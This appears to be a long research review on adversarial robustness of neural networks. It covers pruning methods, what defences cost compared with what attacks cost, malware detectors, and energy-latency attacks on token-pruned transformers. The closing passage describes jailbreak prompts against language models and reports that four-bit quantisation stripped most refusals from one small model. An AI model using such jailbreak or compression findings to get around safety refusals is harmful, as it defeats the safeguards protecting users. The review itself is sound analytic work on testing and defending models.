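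The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change across all possible inputs, not only near one image. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. A network with 47 million parameters could in principle have a constant near 1, while a network with 1 million needs at least about 7. Pruning 90% of the weights raises the minimum by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Because p is the number of free parameters, a hashed network's p includes only the values it stores, however many connections share them.

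The law gives only a minimum, and ordinary training ends up far above it, so large networks trained on clean images still have almost no robust accuracy. The rough formula also leaves out constants, and real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so engineers can't use it to work out how many weights a particular robust classifier needs.

### Trading weights for training images

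Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the need for capacity plays out in practice. They adversarially trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, then fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer training images. As computation increases, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate, by about 39% and 43% respectively when computation doubles.

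By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 had too many weights and was trained on too few images. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about one point better than the record holder, which had 267 million weights. Their formula also predicts that halving the best network size takes only about 10% more computation, with about 2.2 times as many training images. But more images can only shrink the second term towards zero, so beyond a certain point no amount of data makes up for having too few weights.

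Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 500 million images. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach, compared with more than 10²¹ for their best model. The ceiling is partly due to the test itself, because some perturbations within the budget change what the image shows. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, though three researchers from one team are a small sample.

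The record has moved little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches 75.28%, while the 98 networks in that category average 53.44%. Bunzel analysed entries from 2018 to 2024. The leading network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest, plus a step that *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced for networks that are already adversarially trained. Before each activation function, this step blocks small variations around a channel's average value, which limits how much a perturbation can change the activations. No gradient passes through the blocked region, so the gain needs to be checked with an attack that treats the step as the identity function when calculating gradients.

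Small networks are much less robust than the leading ones, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained. A new training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gave an unpruned ResNet-18 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 25 points below the leader. The only method that did better in that comparison needed several times as much compute. Size explains only part of the gap, because Bartoldson and colleagues' networks also learned from hundreds of millions of extra images. About 50% is a sensible yardstick for pruned ResNet-18s.

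### When to prune, and which weights

Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and found 26 methods that aim to make a network both sparse and robust. They sort these methods by when pruning happens relative to adversarial training.

| When pruning happens | Number of methods | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| After | 15 | Train the full network adversarially, prune it, then fine-tune the remaining weights, usually on adversarial examples |
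| Before | 6 | Search for a promising sparse subnetwork, then usually train it adversarially from scratch |
| During | 5 | Remove and restore weights throughout a single adversarial training run |

The simplest rule is to remove the weights closest to zero, as in ordinary pruning. Some methods first add a penalty or a size constraint to adversarial training, which shrinks the weights that matter least for robustness, and then remove the smallest. The most common approach gives each weight or filter a separate importance score, so a small weight can be kept if robustness depends on it.

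Designers also have to decide how to spread the pruning across layers. Removing the same share of weights from every layer can leave small layers with too few, while a larger layer might still have more than it needs. The last layer of the digit reader has 5,120 weights, so cutting 99% of them would leave 51, or about five for each digit. Global pruning sets one target for the whole network and lets each layer keep a different share.

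### How HYDRA learns what to keep

HYDRA, which Vikash Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, learns its importance scores from adversarial examples. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, set out the procedure that HYDRA shares with several later methods:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one a score proportional to its magnitude.
3. Keep the k weights with the highest scores and treat the rest as zero.
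4. Run PGD against this pruned network to make adversarial examples, and calculate the loss on them.
5. Adjust the scores to lower that loss, then return to step 3 with the new scores.
6. After a set number of rounds, remove the low-scoring weights for good and fine-tune the rest adversarially.

In step 5, a small change in a score usually doesn't change which weights are in the top k, so the step has the same difficulty as an attack on a rounded image. HYDRA solves this the same way, by passing the gradient straight through the selection step. Each score's gradient is then its weight multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the value in that weight's position.

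Suppose a layer has four weights and the designer wants to keep two.

| Weight | Starting score | Rate of change of the loss | Gradient of the score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| −0.3 | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The new scores are the old ones minus the gradients. HYDRA starts by keeping 0.5 and −0.3, as pruning by magnitude would. But the loss on adversarial examples would fall quickly if the third position were positive instead of zero, so after one update the weight of 0.2 has a higher score than the weight of −0.3 and returns to the network.

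The weakness of this method is that tiny changes in the scores can swap many weights in or out. *S2AP* addresses this in each round by first shifting the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then updating them using the gradient at that point. This favours selections that still work when the scores change a little. With a ResNet-18 and 90% of its weights removed, robust accuracy rose from 46.76% to 47.27% for HYDRA and from 49.47% to 50.34% for HARP, a related method that also learns how much to prune from each layer. HYDRA's gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than one point. *S2AP* also changes how the remaining weights are fine-tuned, so better selection may not account for all of the gain.

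In 2019, Shupeng Gui and colleagues proposed Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC), which treats pruning, low-rank factorisation and quantisation as limits on the weights in a single adversarial training problem. Training looks for weights that together resist attack and satisfy those limits, so the designer doesn't have to choose an order for the steps.

### What a common test showed

The 26 methods were hard to compare because their designers used different networks, sparsity levels and attacks. Only nine had published AutoAttack results, though some of the others predate it. Piras and colleagues obtained working code for 11 methods and used it to prune ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They ran AutoAttack on every test image at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after unstructured pruning.

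| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| FlyingBird (prunes during training) | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| Magnitude pruning, same share per layer | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
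| Magnitude pruning, share varies by layer | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to stay above 40% with 99% of the weights removed. Both adjust the amount of pruning layer by layer, and Piras and colleagues suspect that this is why the two methods did better.

HARP lost about four points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and no more on the way to 99%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 81.30% to more than 83%. If missing weights had caused the loss, removing nine-tenths of the remaining weights should have made it worse. Fine-tuning may instead have traded some robustness for clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder task, HARP's robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from 23.35% at 90% sparsity to 12.56% at 99%, evidently because the network no longer had enough capacity.

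The tests for *S2AP* gave different numbers for the same methods. HARP had 49.47% at 90% sparsity and 42.24% at 99%, and HYDRA had 46.76% and 36.10%. The two studies used different training recipes, and their results for the same method differ by up to four points, so gaps of a point or two between methods in either study mean little.

Removing whole filters usually reduced robust accuracy more than removing scattered weights, which fits Barsbey and colleagues' finding that sensitive directions persist under adversarial training. HARP had a robust accuracy of 41.59% after 90% structured pruning, nearly four points less than after 90% unstructured pruning. The exception was TwinRep, which trains each weight as the product of two numbers so that many shrink towards zero. Its robust accuracy was 44.30% with 90% of the filters removed.

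### How earlier claims changed

In every comparison Piras and colleagues could make, robustness was lower in the common test than in the original paper, by 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points. TwinRep's paper reported 49.30% for a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but the common test gave 42.93%. FlyingBird fell from 50.97% to 46.49%. RADMM fell from 47.00% with 93.75% of the weights removed to 43.68% with fewer removed.

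The original figures were measured with PGD, which is generally a weaker attack than AutoAttack. That probably explains much of the drop, but Piras and colleagues also retrained the networks and had trouble reproducing some methods. RST, which looks for a robust subnetwork inside a network with random weights, scored about 15 points below its published results. Piras and colleagues have invited its designers to submit their own networks.

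Piras and colleagues drew robustness curves using a second attack, tuned for each network, that searches for the smallest successful perturbation for each image. One run gives the whole curve. Among the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

Plain magnitude pruning did surprisingly well once each layer could keep a different share of its weights. Piras and colleagues set those shares with LAMP, a formula that calculates them from the weights and needs no extra training. It recovered 2 to 7 points, as the last two rows of the table show. With 99% of the weights removed from a ResNet-18, LAMP did better than five of the ten specialised methods and came within a quarter of a point of RADMM. Few of the papers that proposed complicated criteria had compared them with a simple one.

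### Compressing first and training adversarially afterwards

Most of these methods begin with full adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tried to avoid this step. They trained networks on clean images, compressed them by removing filters or rounding to eight bits, and then trained the compressed networks on adversarial examples for only three epochs. For comparison, they also compressed networks that had been adversarially trained for 20 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, apparently under 20-step PGD. The uncompressed, adversarially trained network had 57.22%.

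| Starting network | After compression | After fine-tuning on clean images | After fine-tuning on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pruned | 0.00% | 0.00% | 56.99% |
| Ordinary, eight-bit | 0.09% | 0.01% | 60.03% |
| Adversarially trained, pruned | 35.31% | 3.26% | 57.13% |
| Adversarially trained, eight-bit | 58.08% | 3.98% | 57.23% |

In the third column, fine-tuning on clean images destroyed nearly all the robustness that remained after compression. Rounding to eight bits did no harm until the network was fine-tuned. This is a risk for anyone compressing a robust network, because engineers routinely fine-tune after pruning to restore accuracy.

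On CIFAR-10, adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while adversarial fine-tuning took about 14 minutes, or 10 on a compressed network. Three epochs would take about 18 minutes at the pace of full adversarial training, so the fine-tuning times evidently exclude the ordinary training that has to come first.

The claim that fine-tuning matches full adversarial training is less well supported than the table suggests, because the baseline is weak. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested a larger network, a WideResNet-50, with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The adversarially trained original had 19.99% robust accuracy and the fine-tuned eight-bit copy had 20.77%. An appendix gives 15.89% and 17.09% for what appears to be the same comparison. The compressed copy was about as robust as the original in both versions, but a well-trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, reaches about 50% under the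 full AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the pruned network had 11.88% robust accuracy and the uncompressed one had 3.09%, which suggests that 20 epochs were not enough to train the original properly. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training was sub-optimal on this dataset.

In these experiments, three epochs can recover what 20 achieved, even when the network is compressed. No one has yet tested whether three epochs can produce a compressed network with 45% or 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, as the best pruning methods do.

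### Would a small network do as well?

To get a robust network with a million weights, a designer could prune a large one or train a small one adversarially from the start. Shaokai Ye and colleagues, who proposed RADMM in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), concluded that pruning was necessary. In their experiments, small networks trained from scratch could not combine robustness with good clean accuracy, even when they started from the large network's initial weights. The collapse of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks also supports this conclusion, since a pruned network starts from a robust solution and so avoids the stage of training at which small networks collapse.

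The later tests weaken this conclusion but don't settle the question. Ye and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which lowered RADMM's figures by several points. Methods that prune before training also do reasonably well, although they train a sparse network from scratch. One of them, RobustBird, reached 44.60% with a ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, more than HYDRA or RADMM, which both inherit weights from a robust network, so inheriting trained weights is not essential. But RobustBird searches for its sparse pattern inside a larger network, and Piras and colleagues did not test a dense network with the same number of weights. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of a pruned network's robustness comes from pruning and how much a well-trained dense network of that size would also have.

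The number of weights in a pruned network is a poor guide to its speed. Unstructured pruning removes weights scattered throughout the network, which gives little speedup on ordinary hardware. Piras and colleagues' benchmark reports no running times, so its most impressive results, at 99% sparsity, show fewer weights but not shorter running times. Structured pruning produces a smaller network that any processor can run faster, but most methods lose more robustness that way.

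These pruning and fine-tuning experiments give only one timing: adversarial fine-tuning fell from 14 minutes to 10, a saving of less than a third. Bartoldson and colleagues' dense network, with 79 million weights, needs less than a third of the operations of the larger network it beat, on ordinary hardware and without pruning.

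## What does a defence cost, and how much does it add to the attacker's cost?

The least demanding defences about double training time, while the most demanding make each prediction take more than a thousand times as long. Some defences make attacks slower only by slowing every pass through the model, which delays the defender on every input but the attacker only on the inputs worth attacking. Compression instead reduces the compute needed to run a model and, for anyone who has the weights, to attack it.

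### What goes into defence overhead

A defence can use little of one resource and a lot of another. Training uses compute once per version of the model, but running the defence uses resources for as long as the model is in use. Latency is the time one prediction takes, and throughput is the number of predictions a machine completes per second. A graphics processor (GPU) can run ten copies of an input side by side, so a defence that needs ten passes may barely change latency while cutting throughput by up to a factor of ten. Memory matters most on phones and other small devices. Energy use depends on both the computation and the hardware. Any accuracy lost on clean inputs also counts against a defence, because it affects users whether or not anyone attacks.

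Researchers usually report overhead as a ratio to the undefended model, so the figure depends on what they count in the undefended model's time. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, report an overhead of 1.76 times for a defended detector of malicious Windows programs. The undefended network handled 20,475 files per second and the defended one 11,638, a difference of about 37 microseconds per file. These timings exclude feature extraction, which they did beforehand. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, timed the extraction of similar features at about 0.26 seconds per file. The defence would add about 0.01% to that time.

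### Training costs

Adversarial training with K steps of PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step to find the input gradient, then one more of each to update the weights. That makes K + 1 forward-backward passes where ordinary training needs one, or eight for the common choice of K = 7. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) attacked only half of each batch in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, which would reduce the eight passes to the equivalent of 4.5. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi quote 8 to 12 times the ordinary training time for malware classifiers.

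Adversarial training takes less time with fewer attack steps. Training on single-step examples needs only two passes, but it can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM and loses its robustness to PGD. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, mixed several kinds of single-step attack with random noise, so that the network never trained against one fixed attacker. Training took 4.69 milliseconds per batch on MNIST instead of 2.48, or 1.9 times as long. Under 50-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network kept 70% accuracy, against 6% for an undefended one. On three small regression tasks, robust training ran slightly faster than ordinary training, which Arce and colleagues attributed to less optimised code for ordinary training. Such differences in code can easily hide small overheads.

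In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) replace the attack with a penalty that discourages the model's output from changing quickly in the direction in which the training data become more or less common. The lighter version of their method needs only first derivatives with respect to the input, so it should need at most a few passes, plus a model of the training data that the defender can discard afterwards. The defender gives up the worst-case search, and Kozyra and Reinert point out that their construction does not formally bound the model's errors.

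### Paying on every prediction

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer, so a vote over 100 copies needs 100 forward passes per prediction. A guarantee needs many more, because the defender has to show statistically how large the majority would be across all possible noisy copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that at least 93.3% of all possible noisy copies would get it. With 10,000 unanimous copies, that lower bound rises to 99.93%, which supports a guarantee over a larger perturbation. For malware detectors, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi put the overhead of smoothing at 4 to 22 times.

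Arce and colleagues also built a defence that works at prediction time and assumes an attacker may have altered the input image. For each of 100 stored training images, it estimates how likely an attacker would have been to turn that image into the one received. It then averages the network's answers for the stored images, using those likelihoods as weights, and repeats this for five versions of the network drawn from a probability distribution over its weights. On MNIST, the defence increased the time per image from 1.60 to 2,470 milliseconds, a factor of about 1,500. On the regression tasks, whose inputs are short lists of measurements, the time rose from about 0.6 to 3.4 milliseconds, a factor of roughly five. The device must also keep the training images in memory.

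The thousandfold slowdown brings only a small gain in robustness on MNIST. Accuracy under PGD was 81%, compared with 70% for the network trained on mixed attacks, but accuracy on clean images was 89% instead of 97%. Few applications would accept that trade-off when training on mixed attacks adds nothing to prediction time.

Structural defences can need more memory instead. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba try to reduce aliasing, the distortion that appears when a system samples a detailed pattern too coarsely. They enlarge a layer's grid of values before the non-linear step, by at most a factor of two in each direction, and shrink it again afterwards. The number of values to store grows with the square of this factor, so a factor of two means storing four times as many.

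The malware defence with the 1.76 overhead saves computation by concentrating on files the network is uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by running the network ten times with random units switched off. For an uncertain file, it uses a second model and rounds the features more coarsely. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report that the average attack success rate fell from 72.3% to 34.4%. The attack they designed for the defence succeeded less often (31.5%) than ordinary 20-step PGD (35.2%), which suggests they could have tuned their attack further.

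Their cost comparison has a larger problem. They price a million files a day at $133 for the undefended detector, $235 for theirs and $1,334 for adversarial training, and conclude that their defence saves $401,000 a year. But $133 is the price of renting their GPU for 24 hours at $5.56 an hour. At 20,475 files per second, a million files take 49 seconds and cost about eight cents. They also assume that an adversarially trained detector costs ten times as much to run, but the 8 to 12 times they quote is for training. An adversarially trained network of the same design runs at the same speed as the original. In their tests it also let fewer attacks through (28.6%), so adversarial training looks both cheaper and stronger for a detector that handles many files.

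### What the attacker pays

The computation that a white-box attack needs is

steps × restarts × random draws × cost of one forward and backward pass

Attacking a defence that makes random choices takes 1,000 passes per image if the attack uses 20 steps, 5 restarts and 10 draws per step. A defence can increase the number of steps, restarts or draws needed by making adversarial examples harder to find, or it can increase the time per pass by making the model slower. Only an increase in the number of passes is evidence about the decision boundary.

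For a black-box attack, the number of queries matters more. Against the malware defence, Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time and used 2,847 queries on average. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that this makes attacks expensive and easy to detect, but the defended detector can process 2,847 queries in a quarter of a second. The number of queries is an obstacle only if the defender limits them or watches for suspicious patterns, and those protections are separate from the model.

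Compression helps the attacker through the last factor in the formula, the computation per pass. If a compressed model needs a quarter of the computation per pass and a white-box attack takes the same number of steps, the attack needs a quarter of the computation. Undoing saturated logits, as in the rescaled attack on binary networks, adds one division per class. An attacker can also copy the weights from the phone to a GPU and run the attack there.

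Structured pruning gives the attacker this saving, but weight hashing doesn't, and unstructured pruning gives little of it on ordinary hardware.

### One full account, with invented numbers

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and then uses it for 100 million predictions. One forward and backward pass through the original network counts as one unit. A prediction needs only the forward pass, which costs about a third of a unit. The company compares three models:

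- **The undefended model** costs 5 million units to train.
- **The compressed model** needs a quarter of the computation per pass. Training costs 5 million units, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning after compression add 0.25 million. Its input gradients are very small.
- **The adversarially trained model** uses seven-step PGD and costs 40 million units to train.

An attacker wants 10,000 adversarial images. All the figures in the table are invented.

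| | Undefended | Compressed | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (million units) | 5 | 5.25 | 40 |
| Predictions (million units) | 33.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Defender's total (million units) | 38.3 | 13.6 | 73.3 |
| Attack on one image (units) | 10 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Success rate | 100% | 5% with a standard attack, 100% after rescaling | 50% |
| Attacker's cost per success (units) | 10 | 50 with a standard attack, 2.5 after rescaling | 1,000 |

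Adversarial training costs the company 35 million extra units. It costs the attacker 990 extra units per success, or 9.9 million for 10,000 images, so each extra unit the company spends adds about 0.28 units to the attacker's cost.

Under the standard attack, the compressed model appears to be a good defence, because it raises the attacker's cost fivefold and cuts the company's by almost two-thirds. After rescaling, however, attacking it costs a quarter of what attacking the original model would. The attacker's cost falls by 75,000 units and the company's by about 25 million. Dividing the first reduction by the second gives 0.003, which is positive and could easily be mistaken for a small amount of protection. The ratio makes sense only if the defence raises both costs, so a report has to give the two changes separately.

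If the company instead keeps the undefended model but makes every pass ten times slower once the model is in use, the attacker's cost per success rises from 10 units to 100, although the model is no more robust. The company uses 300 million extra units on predictions and the attacker uses 0.9 million extra, so the ratio is again 0.003, this time with both sides using more. If the company made ten times as many predictions, the slow model's ratio would fall to a tenth of that, while the ratio for adversarial training would stay the same because its extra cost ends with training.

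The average cost per success also doesn't show that adversarial training may make some images impossible to attack. In the example, the attack fails on half of the images. If no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget for those images, no amount of computation will find one. An attacker who needs to succeed on one particular image cares more about whether an adversarial example exists for it than about the average cost.

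### A defence sold on high attack time

In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) explicitly aimed to increase the attacker's computing time. They started from adversarial purification, which cleans each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, a well-known version from 2022, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. The aim is to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

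Yeh and colleagues changed this purification process in two ways. At each denoising step, a second network nudges the image in the opposite direction to the one an attacker would choose. They also run a second denoising path on a copy of the image recoloured to match a stored training image, so that an adaptive attacker has to calculate gradients through both paths. They timed purification and an adaptive attack on one GPU, using four test images. The table shows those timings beside the robust accuracy they measured in a larger test with the same kind of attack.

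| Defence | Purification time | Attack time | Attack time ÷ purification time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35 s | 2,509 s | 71 | 80.9% |
| Two paths | 73 s | 7,517 s | 103 | 81.3% |

The second path doubled the defender's time and tripled the attacker's. Robust accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the variation of about 3.5 points between test runs, so the attack was not noticeably less successful. In the larger test, the second path multiplied the attacker's time by 11.6 instead of 3, from 593 seconds per image to 6,881. The attacker's measured slowdown can evidently differ almost fourfold depending on how the experimenters time the defence.

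A ratio of 71 or 103 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how many passes the attack makes. Attacking an undefended classifier with 20 steps of PGD already takes about 60 times as long as one prediction, since each step takes about as long as three forward passes.

Yeh and colleagues reported better results under two other attacks. A stronger version of PGD lowered DiffPure to 46.9% accuracy and the two-path defence to 53.1%. These figures appear to come from 64 images or fewer, in which case the gap would be at most four images. Under DiffAttack, which other researchers designed for diffusion-based purifiers, the two-path defence kept 93.8% accuracy and DiffPure 46.9%. Yeh and colleagues explain that DiffAttack targets a single path, so it was not an adaptive attack on their defence. They also acknowledge that they may have overestimated their defence's robustness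 because they only approximated the gradients.

An attack that saves computation by using a rough gradient can make a defence look stronger than it is, as Yeh and colleagues showed with DiffPure. DiffPure's designers had calculated the gradient for the whole denoising process in one call to a numerical solver. When Yeh and colleagues made a separate call for each of the 100 steps, DiffPure's accuracy on 64 CIFAR-10 images fell from 76.6% to 64.1%.

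The economics favour the attacker. Two hours on one GPU is little computation for an adversarial image that matters, while the defender has to purify every image that arrives. Even if the 73 seconds cover all four test images, a service that receives a million images a day would need about 210 of these GPUs running continuously.

### Comparing 37 malware detectors

When systems differ in both cost and robustness, a single number is not enough to rank them. A Pareto front lists the systems for which no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose detector A takes 1 second per file and catches 90% of attacks, B takes 4 seconds and catches 95%, and C takes 5 seconds and catches 93%. A and B are on the front, and the choice between them depends on whether catching 5 percentage points more attacks justifies 3 more seconds per file. C is not on the front because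 B is faster and catches more attacks.

Ponte and colleagues used this method to compare 37 versions of a three-level Windows malware detector. The first level looks for byte patterns from known malware and for hashes of known safe files. The second is a model that uses a file's features without running it. The third runs the file in an emulator, which simulates Windows, and a neural network analyses the record of the file's behaviour. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file.

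The standard version sends every file that the second level doesn't flag as malicious to the emulator, so safe files go through the whole pipeline and the average time is at least 4 seconds per file. The other 36 versions accept a file immediately if the second level's estimated probability of malware is below δ, reject it if the probability is above 1 − δ, and send only the remaining files to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, in each of three families of systems. The first family filters files only when the detector is in use. The second also trains the feature-reading model on fewer files, and the third trains both models on fewer.

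Without attacks, filtering greatly reduced emulation time while detection remained accurate. The version that filtered most heavily in the third family trained its behaviour model on 3,373 emulator reports instead of 67,611. At 8.1 seconds each, that is about 8 hours of emulation instead of 152. This version still caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms, and it was among the fastest in use.

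Ponte and colleagues took 700 malware samples and disguised them by inserting harmless content from ordinary programs or adding bytes at the end. They counted an attack as successful if any disguised version of a sample got through. The slow standard system was the most robust under almost every assumption about the attacker's knowledge, and the third family was the least. In the heavily filtered version, an attacker who fooled the second level had usually fooled the whole system, and the behaviour model caught almost nothing that reached it. A moderate threshold worked better. The best version in the third family lost less than ten percentage points of detection on average compared with the standard system.

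Here, examining fewer files and learning from fewer examples reduced the systems' resource use but also made them weaker. The detector's designer can choose a point on the Pareto front, but tuning δ doesn't remove the trade-off.

Ponte and colleagues built all of these attacks against the early levels and then transferred them to the whole system, so they describe their robustness figures as upper bounds. An attacker could instead query the whole system and wait for the emulator at each of the 500 queries, which would take about 67 minutes per file. Repeating that for 700 files and 37 systems, one query at a time, would take more than three years. The delay therefore hinders researchers testing the systems far more than it hinders a criminal, who needs to get only one file through.

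### Attacks that slow a model down

The malware experiments also showed that an attack can slow the defender's system even when it fails. The disguises make files larger, which slows feature extraction. Files that get past the first two levels go to the emulator, and they take more than 30 times as long to process as files settled at the second level. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could use this to overload the system.

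Other attacks aim only at a model's running cost. They work on models that adjust the amount of computation to the input, such as a vision transformer with token pruning. The transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a token. Comparing every token with every other takes computation that grows with the square of their number, so the model saves time by dropping the tokens that seem unimportant for a particular image. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, call a model efficiency-vulnerable if a small perturbation δ can push its cost close to that of the unpruned model:

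C(x + δ) ≈ C_dense

Here C is the cost of processing an input. The attack they studied, DeSparsify, uses PGD with a different loss. One term pushes the importance scores of the tokens towards equality, so that the model has no reason to drop any of them. Another term tries to keep the original answer, so that nobody notices. With a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps, the attack had this effect on a transformer called DeiT-Small:

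| Situation | Billions of operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No token pruning | 4.54 | 83.3% |
| Token pruning | 3.12 | 83.5% |
| Token pruning, under attack | 3.98 | 65.1% |
| Token pruning, under attack, with defence | 3.26 | 73.7% |
| Token pruning, no attack, with defence | 3.16 | 76.5% |

The attack cut the computation saved by token pruning from 31.4% to 12.4%. The defence resizes each image by a random amount, smooths it with a filter and applies JPEG compression. It restores most of the saving but lowers accuracy on clean images by seven percentage points, which is a large loss to accept for a 31% saving. Goyal and colleagues argue that combining three transformations makes an adaptive attack harder. However, attackers have already defeated random resizing and JPEG compression when they were used to protect accuracy.

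Weight pruning, quantisation and weight hashing are not vulnerable to this attack if the compressed network does the same calculation for every input. Their savings then hold whatever the attacker submits, which is a clear security advantage over methods that vary the amount of computation by input.

### Energy and carbon

Energy measurements could in principle put training, inference and attacks on one scale, but few exist. Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024) describe *Towards Sustainable SecureML* as the first study of the carbon footprint of adversarial machine learning. They used a software tool to estimate the energy use and carbon emissions of a small MNIST network on a rented computer without a GPU. At almost every budget, the adversarially trained network's emissions were about 30% to 50% higher than the ordinary network's.

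That result is weaker than it looks. Dividing the energy by the running time gives about 47 watts in almost every row of the results, so the tool probably assumed a constant power draw, in which case the carbon figures add no information beyond the running times. The running times also rise steadily with the attack budget, by 16 or 17 seconds per 0.1 increase for the ordinary network under FGSM. One FGSM step takes the same time whatever its size, so the figures look like a running total.

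Hasan and colleagues also proposed an index, the absolute value of the relative change in carbon emissions divided by the relative change in accuracy under attack. They call a defence "Eco-Costly" if the index is above 1 and "Eco-Efficient" if it is below 1. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy from 83.7% to 95.1% and emissions by 43%, for an index of 3.16 (Eco-Costly). At ε = 0.5, it raised accuracy from 0.31% to 13.8% and emissions by 45%, for an index of 0.01 (Eco-Efficient). The second network is nearly useless under attack, but it gets the better score because its starting accuracy was close to zero.

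For larger models, operation counts give a rough estimate of energy use. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train their most robust CIFAR-10 network. If a processor performs 10¹² operations per joule, an optimistic assumption, that comes to about 280 kilowatt-hours. They estimated that reaching the ceiling on robust accuracy would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 280 billion kilowatt-hours at the same efficiency, which is close to the United Kingdom's annual electricity use.

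Throughput figures depend on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of inputs a processor handles at once. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report 11,638 files per second for their whole defence at a batch size of 64, but 1.26 million, more than 100 times as many, for the network's calculations alone at a batch size of 256. Differences in how papers measure speed can therefore be larger than the real difference in speed between their defences.

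Published cost figures also tend to leave out tuning. Goyal and colleagues tried a range of image sizes, filter widths and JPEG qualities, and all six orders of the three transformations, before choosing their defence, but their cost figures cover only the final version. Attackers also try different losses, step sizes and scaling constants before an attack works. They do this search once and can then reuse the attack on every image, so the cost per image falls as the number of images grows.

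## Do the same trade-offs appear in large language models?

Compression affects the safety of large language models less predictably than it affects the robustness of image classifiers. Rounding weights to four bits left refusals intact in some models, removed most of them in one small model and increased them in another. Ordinary quality tests did not detect the losses. Classifiers that screen a model's traffic now cost very little to run, but they protect only models that stay on a developer's servers, so compressed copies on phones and laptops have to rely on their own training.

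### From pixels to prompts

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token by 0.03 as they could a pixel value, so the perturbation budgets used in image research have no close equivalent. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to draw out an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Datasets have no labels for whether the model's answers are harmful, so researchers usually use a second language model to judge them, and the measured rate depends partly on that judge.

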